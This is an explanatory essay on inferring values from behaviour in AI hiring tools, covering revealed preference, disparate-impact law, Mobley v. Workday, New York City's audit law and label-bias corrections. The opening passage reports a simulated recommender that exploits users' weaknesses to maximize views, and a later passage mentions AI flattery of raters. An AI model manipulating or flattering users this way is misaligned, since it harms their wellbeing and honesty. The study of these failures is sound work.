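Learning people's errors is also risky, because a system can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender whose users respond both to what they enjoy and to tricks like cliffhangers. A system that knew both and tried to maximize completed views got users to finish about 77% of videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that picked the videos users would enjoy most got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off. The exact figures depend on the simulation's formulas. A recruitment site that earned a fee for each interview would have a similar incentive to learn which names a client passes over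 and stop sending candidates with those names.

Kleinberg and colleagues call any task that aims to infer a mental state the data do not record an "inversion problem". They compare it to sonar, which can convert echo times into distances only because physicists know how sound travels in water. They suggest using a small survey to correct the behavioral data, as Agan and colleagues proposed for social media, but say formal methods for doing this are mostly undeveloped.

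### Conduct and professions as evidence

The argument for inferring values from what people do, rather than what they say, is that statements are easy to make and shaped by social pressure. Most of the Milwaukee employers said they would probably hire a drug offender, but few called one back. Behavior is also easy to record, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, acknowledges that a system that learns from it can respond to situations as they arise. AI researchers have largely followed this approach. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They trace this reliance to the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose.

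Social pressure also shapes behavior. A recruiter might reject applicants because her manager would, even though she privately disagrees. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about someone who puts career before relationships, whose choices look the same whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations.

Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, and that some want to harm others. People also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has never had much may stop asking for more. A system that learned from such choices could preserve discrimination by treating its effects as what the victims want. For example, women who never applied to a university that openly preferred men would look uninterested. Gabriel concludes that learning from people's existing choices can't by itself make AI ethical, because people could be mistaken.

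The case for professions is that they state what people are prepared to defend. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences they reveal. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they rate answers they tend to reward the ones that agree with them. AI companies treat the resulting flattery as a defect, which would make little sense if the ratings were the better evidence of what people value. The gap can also be very large. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF figures that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. (Some of the other adults may think it acceptable without thinking it necessary.)

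But people's stated values are often too vague to follow. A screener can't learn from "We hire on merit" how to weigh a six-month gap between jobs, but might learn it from the recruiter's past decisions.

A third position is that what people do and what they say they value are evidence about different things. A company that wants to forecast how many interviews its recruiters will offer next month should use their callbacks. If it wants to know which decisions they would be ashamed to have on record, it should ask them. This seems right and removes much of the conflict, but a developer building a screener still has to choose what the screener should do. Asking what people would want if they were rational and well informed is not enough either. Gabriel observes that full information and good reasoning are compatible with almost any goal, so a well-informed person may still be a bigot. Edelman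 and colleagues add that deciding what counts as "full information" requires a judgment from outside the person's preferences.

### Standards from outside the person

Learning values from individuals is hardest when the individual is a committed bigot. A bigoted recruiter's decisions might match their sincerely stated values perfectly, and a screening system that followed both would still wrong the applicants.

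For some tasks, the right standard is already written down. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of baseball umpires, whose calls form an irregular oval although the rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle. A developer of a robot umpire can program the rectangle without inferring anyone's values from the calls.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake in that role. For a system that screens job applicants, this would include the applicants themselves, whose interests the recruiter's choices may not reflect. Gabriel similarly thinks that, because people hold different but reasonable moral views, finding fair principles they can all endorse matters more than identifying the true ones. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent the reasons behind people's values,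 so that they could distinguish a change of mind that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. They describe this approach as still mostly theoretical.

Kazeev and Phan distrust negotiation because the parties might agree on something discriminatory. They instead propose a system whose objective is competence, subject to fixed requirements of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Once it meets those requirements, it can adapt to local values, for example in how much weight its career advice gives to family.

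They consider the objection that nobody elected the people who would write the floor. They reply that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that training on "human preferences" means training on the preferences of whichever raters a company paid. This is a good reply to the claim that current methods are democratic, but it doesn't give the people who would write the floor any authority. They also suggest that developers publish the floor, explain it and let affected communities challenge it. This answers the objection better, though it brings back some of the negotiation they distrust.

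Another objection is that the floor reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defense of it comes from a particular tradition, but say that each part can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against facts, competence against results, honesty against the system's own internal estimates, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. They say that views about gender roles, by contrast, have no such external benchmark.

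That reply creates a problem for anyone who hopes the floor will prevent discrimination. If two candidates are equally good, a screener that always picks the White one gets equally good results, so requiring competence doesn't rule out discrimination. Requiring predictability doesn't either, since the St George's program consistently took points from every applicant with a non-European name. The program broke the Race Relations Act, and the floor would forbid a system from helping an employer evade such a law. But Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness by how predictably rules apply, not by what they require, and the floor gives much less protection where the law permits discrimination. They clearly want AI to reject caste segregation and similar practices. For that, they would need to add equal treatment as a separate norm and defend it on moral grounds.

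### When a disavowal should count

Even with an outside standard, whether a recruiter sincerely disowns a bias affects whether her second thoughts are worth using as labels. Suppose, with invented percentages, that an observer thinks she is equally likely to be the bigot or the biased egalitarian, and that 95% of egalitarians and 80% of bigots would say that race should not count. Her saying so raises the probability that she is an egalitarian only from 50% to 54%. Suppose also that 60% of egalitarians but only 10% of bigots would ask for files without names, even though removing the names slows their work. That request alone would raise the probability from 50% to 86%. An act that makes things harder for the person is therefore better evidence than a statement that almost anyone would make. Some statements also make things harder for the person, as Joe Collier's did when he reported his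 own medical school.

A disavowal should also be reasonably stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed what people said about their own values. In another study they cite, participants sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If a recruiter disowns a bias only when the previous question was about fairness, her answer is weak evidence of what she values. But when someone changes her mind because of a good argument, her new view may reflect her values better than the old one did.

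The most informative test may be how a recruiter responds to correction. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) suggests using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people bring their choices into line with their considered judgments. The paper presents this as a way to avoid both leaving people's mistakes uncorrected and nudging everyone toward the same choice despite real differences in what they want. A screening algorithm could show the recruiter two files that differ only in the name, one she accepted and one she rejected, and ask whether she stands by both decisions. If she changes one, the difference was probably bias. If she defends both by appealing to race, it was a preference. If she finds a new fault in the rejected file, the test is inconclusive, though it would not be if she kept finding new faults.

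A recruiter who resists correction may still be sincere, because she may know something the records omit. The test also loses its value if her employer makes agreement a condition of keeping her job, since agreeing then takes as little commitment as professing the norm did. The equivalent evidence for an institution is whether it spends money and effort enforcing its policy, which Earnest allegedly did not do with its fair-lending policy.

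### When the stated norm is the worse guide

These tests can show that people really hold a norm, but not that the norm is a good one. Kleinberg and colleagues note that quick, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when the environment is predictable and people have practiced a lot. An experienced nurse might recognize a deteriorating patient before any symptom on the official checklist appears, and a model trained to follow the checklist would not learn that skill. Recruiters are less likely to have this kind of expertise because they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

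Some stated norms are themselves discriminatory. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which majorities in many countries reject homosexuality, and estimate that those countries together have well over two billion adults. A landlord in one of them might say that nobody should rent to a gay couple, yet keep renewing the lease of a couple he knows to be gay because they are good neighbors. His conduct would be fairer than his stated norm, but a system that treated the norm as the target and the conduct as the error would advise him to evict them. Similarly, an assistant that helped Huckleberry Finn act on his stated values would help him turn in Jim, who has escaped slavery.

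## Disparate-impact law and mandatory bias audits

A law against discrimination makes a society's stated norm enforceable. A court doesn't have to decide whether a recruiter sincerely holds the norm, because the law also binds people who reject it. American law forbids disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. It also forbids disparate impact, which means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice.

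### Intent and effect

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate-impact claims in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Until 1965 the company openly kept Black workers at a North Carolina power station in its lowest-paid department. When it dropped that policy, it required a high-school diploma for a transfer out of the department, and soon added aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees hired earlier without diplomas were doing the better jobs well. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful, whatever the company had intended, because they had no demonstrated connection to the work. A model trained on a company's old hiring decisions can similarly preserve earlier discrimination.

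A disparate-impact claim in employment has three steps. The applicant must first identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its needs.

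Suppose an employer's screening model copies its recruiters and passes fewer Black applicants. At the second step, the employer needs evidence that people with high scores do the job better. High accuracy in predicting the recruiters' decisions would show only that the model copies them well, and a model trained on those decisions may not provide that evidence. Li and colleagues' imitation of recruiters, for example, could not predict which interviewees the company would hire. At the third step, an applicant might propose an alternative like the researchers' bandit algorithm, which chose a more diverse group with little reduction in estimated hires.

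A disparate-treatment claim over the same model would be harder to win. The recruiters whose prejudice it learned did not decide the new applicant's case, and the developer may have wanted only accuracy. The claim would be easier to win if someone had made race an input, as at St George's.

### The four-fifths rule

As a rule of thumb for the first step, federal agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 20/30 = 0.67, which is below 0.8.

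The gap must also be too large to attribute to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 20% differ by 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With 200 in each group, the same rates differ by 2.3 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

A ratio of selection rates can also make a large difference look small. An employer that accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although it rejects the second group four times as often.

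The correspondence audits show that hiring can pass this test and still be discriminatory. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, which would fail, but Kline and colleagues' give 0.92, which would pass easily even though they found discrimination.

### Mobley v. Workday

In a closely watched American case, Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 over its hiring software, which many large companies use to handle job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. His résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his graduation in 1995, so software could have inferred his race and age. He alleges that Workday's tools rely on biased training data and reflect the biases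 of the employers that use them.

Workday argued that it supplies software and is not the employer. A judge dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin then accepted the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding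 whom to hire.

Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them what it does. The employers would lack the knowledge required for a claim of intentional discrimination, so apparently nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor counted as an agent.

The order let the disparate-impact claims go ahead and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under existing precedent, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

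In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective action on age discrimination. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute gives impact claims only to employees, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country agree. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). AARP, which represents older Americans, has supported impact claims in the case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. In June 2026 Lin ruled that California law could apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment.

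The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent classes of applicants. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could carry over the biases that shaped those workforces. Workday disputes this, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says that the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only if a customer turns them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people in the collective. These points matter because a disparate-impact claim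 must first identify a specific practice, and a class needs a practice its members have in common.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. On its own, this is weak evidence that the features make no difference. People join such a lawsuit because employers have rejected them, so their declarations would describe many rejections whether or not the features made a difference. A useful comparison would measure the gap in results between groups among all applicants, with and without each feature. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert could not analyze the age gap.

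Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. As of December 2026, no court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

### New York City's audit law

A plaintiff like Mobley has to obtain the relevant numbers from the company through a lawsuit. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* instead requires some employers to publish them. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts as substantially assisting or replacing discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations,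 depending on how they use its output.

An employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age or disability. The auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

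For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, where they found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no report might not use the kind of software the law covers, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. They call this uncertainty "null compliance".

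*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which covers 116 audits found by November 2024, notes that 96% of the published ratios Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. But the published audits are a self-selected sample, because employers with poor results have good reason not to post them. A low ratio could help someone sue under federal law, where damages can be much larger than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city law's effect on discrimination is therefore unknown.

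The city's enforcement was weak as well. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that a State Comptroller audit in December 2025 found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the responsible city agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency also handled complaints inconsistently and made few proactive checks, but has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. In November 2026 the agency had more money and staff and a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect the agency to enforce the law more aggressively generally.

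### What a passing ratio can hide

Better enforcement would not fix the ratio itself, which takes no account of qualifications. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and a tool selects only qualified applicants. In the first table row below, it treats qualified people in both groups alike and fails the four-fifths test. In the second, it favors qualified members of A and passes:

| | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Selected from A | Selected from B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
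|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects half the qualified in each group | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Selects 80% of the qualified in A, 60% in B | 50 | 70 | 40 | 42 | 0.95 |

The second tool creates the same unwarranted disparity as the admissions panel in the postcode example. An auditor who had only the selection rates would clear the second tool and flag the first. To tell the tools apart, the auditor would need a trustworthy measure of who is qualified, and neither the city's rules nor most employers' records provide one.

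Combining data from several jobs can also hide a disparity. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had unusual access to data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they analyzed about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The label "current employee" depends on earlier hiring decisions, so a model could learn whatever shaped those decisions, as Amazon's tool may have done.

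Across all positions, Pymetrics's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately and found that 10.6% of those with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, defined as a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Pymetrics had tried to remove such disparities from every model before using it.

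Combining results from models used for different jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose one model recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.67. If a second model recommends 50 of 100 White applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants for a different job, the combined totals are 110 and 100, and the ratio rises to 0.91. The Black applicants rejected by the first model are no better off. Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should report results for each position, and point out that the guidance on Local Law 144 doesn't address the problem.

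They also found a harm that doesn't show up in ratios calculated for each position separately. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In Kline and colleagues' experiment on employers, rejections did match what independent decisions would produce. An applicant whom one vendor's models consistently mark down may therefore have fewer real chances than their number of applications suggests. An employer can't see this in its own records, which is a practical reason to hold vendors accountable too.

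For tools that score people, measuring at the median can also understate the disparity at the cutoff an employer actually uses. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 54% of one and 46% of the other score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, it will choose about 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.66.

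Missing data make all these figures less certain. Roughly 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools that passed the four-fifths test in published audits could have failed it, depending on which groups the applicants with missing data belonged to.

An audit of one tool can also miss what happens before and after it is used. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. If everyone else was male, women were hired at about 0.93 times the rate of men. The paper still found five disparities between registration and hiring, arising from factors including the mix of vacancies, the keywords staff chose, the software's filtering and employers' choices.

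### Federal retreat and rules elsewhere

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley the year before, citing its own guidance on algorithms, which it later deleted. The order does not end disparate-impact claims in employment, because Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and applicants can bring them without the government's help. Mobley's case has continued on that basis.

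Agencies have more control over rules they wrote themselves. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organizations that receive its funding. That repeal leaves a larger gap in enforcement than the order does in employment, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under such regulations.

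The law firm Fisher Phillips predicted in May 2025 that federal disparate-impact cases would decline and that state agencies and private plaintiffs would bring more. Massachusetts's settlement with the lender Earnest two months later fits that forecast.

California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law, including its ban on unjustified disparate impact, to software used in hiring, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A court or agency can consider whether an employer tested its software for bias and how good the testing was. This gives employers a reason to test carefully, whereas Local Law 144 requires only that they publish the results of a test.

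Colorado went further in a 2024 law that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to the end of June 2026, and HR Dive still reported that date in March. Legislators have since revised the law again, so the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to what Colorado employers must do.

The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk and places duties on both the companies that develop it and those that use it. Developers must, among other things, examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, a check that might catch biased decision labels. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027.

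### Hidden discrimination and neutral criteria

Supporters of impact liability argue that it covers discrimination nobody could otherwise prove. An intent claim requires evidence of what a recruiter was thinking, and may fail even with that evidence if the recruiter never noticed the bias. Under an impact claim, the employer must justify a pattern of unequal outcomes regardless of what the recruiter was thinking, including when the pattern comes from a model trained on the recruiter's decisions.

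Critics object that disparate-impact theory makes employers answer for group differences they did not cause, even when their criteria are neutral. The tool in the first row of the table treats equally qualified people alike, but an employer using it would have to defend it because more members of one group were qualified. The employer can do so by proving that the criterion is necessary, so a low ratio does not by itself establish liability. But that proof can require an expensive study of how employees perform, and an employer may find it cheaper to adjust its selections until the ratio passes.

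The critics' other complaint is that impact liability pushes employers toward quotas. Trump's order argues that it all but requires racial balancing. The incentive is real, and Wright and colleagues observe that employers and developers have strong reasons to aim for the four-fifths threshold. Such targets can do harm if an employer applies them crudely, as in Li and colleagues' simulation of a quota.

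An employer that changes results to avoid a disparate-impact claim can face a claim of disparate treatment. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer worried about a model's impact ratio therefore has to be careful how it responds, especially if the remedy uses applicants' race.

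The complaint about neutral criteria has more force against some models than others. An employer that requires its truck drivers to have a license can explain how the license relates to the job, but an employer whose model favors people resembling its recruiters' past picks has not yet named a criterion. Asking it to show that those people were better workers seems a modest demand, and one that a careful employer would want to meet before relying on the model.

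## Correcting a model toward the stated norm

A developer who knows that past decisions conflict with the norm the decision-makers profess can correct a model trained on those decisions in several ways. These methods differ mainly in how much the developer has to know.

A developer only has to know which column to delete to remove the protected trait, but in the postcode example this left 12.8 of the panel's 20 points in place. Deleting the obvious proxies as well may not be enough. Karvonen and Marks added a line to résumés without names, listing membership of a college's alumni network. When the prompt included a company's details, language models favored candidates from two historically Black colleges over candidates from two mostly white ones.

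To replace decision labels with outcome labels, a developer needs records of what happened to people, a way to estimate what would have happened to those refused, and a reason to trust that the outcome measures the right thing. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes a widely used American health-care algorithm that failed the last condition. It used medical spending as a measure of medical need and gave white patients higher scores than equally sick Black patients. If the only labels available are a panel's decisions, the developer has to correct those labels.

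### Reweighting the panel's decisions

The panel in the postcode example accepted 60 of every 100 qualified applicants in group B, and its norm implies 80, the rate in group A. One remedy is to make each acceptance in B count for more during training. Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* gives the factor:

factor = (1 − *p*(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the acceptance rate the norm implies, and *v* is the share of deserved acceptances that the panel turned into refusals. With *p* = 0.8 and *v* = 1/4, the factor is 0.4 / 0.15 = 8/3. Sixty acceptances then count as 160, against 40 refusals, and 160 out of 200 is 80%. The weights also change what the postcode predicts:

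| Qualified applicants | Acceptances, A + weighted B | Refusals, A + B | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the postcode | 40 + 720 = 760 | 10 + 180 = 190 | 80% |
| Without it | 360 + 80 = 440 | 90 + 20 = 110 | 80% |

The postcode no longer helps the model predict anything. If the institution ranks the 1,000 qualified applicants for 500 places, they all tie, and a lottery would admit about half of each group. Before the correction, the ranking admitted 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

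The developer could instead relabel, turning 20 of every 40 refusals in B into acceptances. The average comes out the same, but someone has to choose which 20. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, by Jiang and Nachum, prefers weights partly because changing labels could look, legally, like training on falsified data. Jiang and Nachum, who are computer scientists, took this concern from a law review article, and the paper cites no court ruling on it.

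Jiang and Nachum also give a procedure for a developer who doesn't know the factor. The developer chooses a fairness criterion, such as equal acceptance rates, and trains a model with equal weights. If the model accepts too few people in one group, the developer raises the weight on that group's acceptances, lowers the weight on its refusals, and retrains the model, repeating until the gap closes. The procedure assumes that unbiased labels would have met the criterion.

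The two papers also make different assumptions about how a biased panel behaves. Suppose the panel accepts 20% of a certain kind of weaker applicant in group A. If it turns one deserved acceptance in four into a refusal in group B, as Blum and Stangl assume, it accepts 15% of similar applicants there. Weighting by 8/3 raises that to 32%, well above the rate in A. Jiang and Nachum's assumption implies that bias divides everyone's odds of acceptance by the same factor. The panel would then accept only 8.6% of these applicants in B, and the weights would restore exactly 20%. Blum and Stangl's proof still holds because it concerns yes-or-no predictions, and both 20% and 32% are below 50% and so give a no. But an institution that ranks people by score would favor weaker applicants in B over similar applicants in A.

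Real bias may fit neither assumption. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, the factor needed to equalize callbacks would be about 1.7 for stronger résumés and 1.4 for weaker ones.

Jiang and Nachum tried their method on five standard datasets, where it usually narrowed the gaps between groups but somewhat reduced measured accuracy. On census data, for instance, the gap in predictions of high income almost vanished, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. Nobody has unbiased labels for such datasets, so these tests can't show whether the method recovers them. To run a test with known answers, the researchers took images of handwritten digits and changed the labels on a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on the altered labels was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. Weighting brought accuracy back to 96.2%, but it relied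 on the researchers specifying that a tenth of the digits should be 2s, and few institutions know the equivalent figure for their own decisions.

### Where the missing facts could come from

The calculation for the panel used each applicant's group, a measure of who was qualified, and the size of the past bias.

Applicants can state their group on a monitoring form, like the one UCCA introduced after the St George's case, though many people leave such questions blank. The measure of qualification must come from outside the panel. It could be an exam marked without names, or current staff could judge a sample of old files with names and addresses hidden.

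The size of the bias is usually the hardest thing to estimate. Blum and Stangl infer it from the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, which works only if the same share of each group deserved to be accepted. A correspondence audit doesn't need that assumption, but it measures how people decide now, and the training data may record their predecessors' decisions.

A wrong estimate can produce a new bias. Suppose the panel noticed a relevant weakness that the exam missed, so that a fair panel would have accepted 70% of B's applicants. The right factor would be (70/30) / (60/40), or about 1.6. A developer who used 8/3 would turn a ten-point disadvantage into a ten-point advantage.

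Using group membership may also conflict with the law on disparate treatment, and the risk probably depends on when the developer uses it. New York City's audit law requires measuring gaps by group. In the postcode example, the developer uses group to set the training weights, but the finished model doesn't take it as an input, so two applicants with identical files get identical scores. Arnold and colleagues propose an adjustment to bail data that goes further, because it changes a defendant's inputs according to race each time the model scores someone. They call its legal standing unclear. They also describe a version that constrains the model's weights during training so that the racial differences in its inputs cancel out. A court using that version could score a defendant without knowing their race.

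### Constraining the model

Under a constraint, the training procedure searches for the most accurate model that also meets a fairness condition. One such condition, equal opportunity, requires the model to accept the same share of the people labeled "yes" in each group.

A developer can require a model to accept the same share of the people the panel accepted in group A as in group B, which the panel is biased against. Blum and Stangl prove that training with this constraint can recover the best model even though the panel's labels are biased. If the panel's wrongful refusals fell at random among the deserving members of B, the members it accepted are still a fair sample of the deserving ones. A model that rejected most of B would reject most of that sample. To satisfy the constraint, it would also have to reject most of the people the panel accepted in A, which would make it too inaccurate.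 The developer does not need to know how large the bias was. If B is no more than a third of the population and the best possible rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the method works for any degree of bias short of refusing everyone in B.

Equalized odds, a stricter condition, does worse. It also requires equal false alarm rates, so the model must accept the same share of people labeled "no" in each group. In B, some of those people are qualified applicants whom the panel wrongly refused. If a model correctly accepts them, they count as false alarms, and the constraint rules the model out.

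The equal-opportunity constraint can also work where reweighting fails. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and group B has 400 people, 100 of them qualified. Two-thirds of B's unqualified members never apply, and the panel wrongly refuses half of its qualified members. The file then contains 50 acceptances among 200 applicants, or 25%. If the panel judged A correctly, A's rate is also 25%, so a developer comparing the two rates would see nothing to reweight, but the equal-opportunity constraint would still recover the right rule.

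These proofs assume unlimited data, equal shares of deserving people in both groups, and wrongful refusals that are unrelated to anything else in the file. The last assumption is the least realistic. A panel might accept B's applicants from famous schools and refuse the rest, so the applicants it accepted would poorly represent B's deserving applicants. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and models, provided the most accurate rule available is fair and meets the paper's definition of robustness.

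### Which kind of equality

All these methods need a precise version of "treat people equally", and the precise versions can contradict one another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- A score means the same thing in every group, so that 80% of the people who score 80% are qualified, whichever group they belong to. This is calibration.
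- Qualified people have the same average score in every group.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in every group.

The second and third conditions generalize the requirement of equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, which is the share of people who are qualified.

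A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *s*₁ the average score of its qualified members and *s*₀ the average score of the others. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so *p s*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀ = *p*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *s*₀/(1 − *s*₁). If both groups have the same *s*₀ and *s*₁, they must also have the same *p*. The only exception is a perfect score, with *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₀ = 0, because the rearrangement would then divide by zero.

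Suppose a calibrated score takes only two values, 80% and 20%, and each group has 100 people:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 32 |
| People scoring 80% | 50, of whom 40 qualified | 20, of whom 16 qualified |
| People scoring 20% | 50, of whom 10 qualified | 80, of whom 16 qualified |
| Qualified people with the low score | 10 / 50 = 20% | 16 / 32 = 50% |
| Unqualified people with the high score | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 68 = 6% |

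Half of B's qualified members get the low score, compared with a fifth of A's. The developer could raise scores in B until the error rates matched, but a member of B with an 80 would then be less likely to be qualified than a member of A with an 80, and anyone using the scores would have a reason to discount B's.

American courts have had this dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly labeled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as high-risk (davidhoze, *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*). The score's defenders replied that it was calibrated, and both sides were right. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are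 nearly equal.

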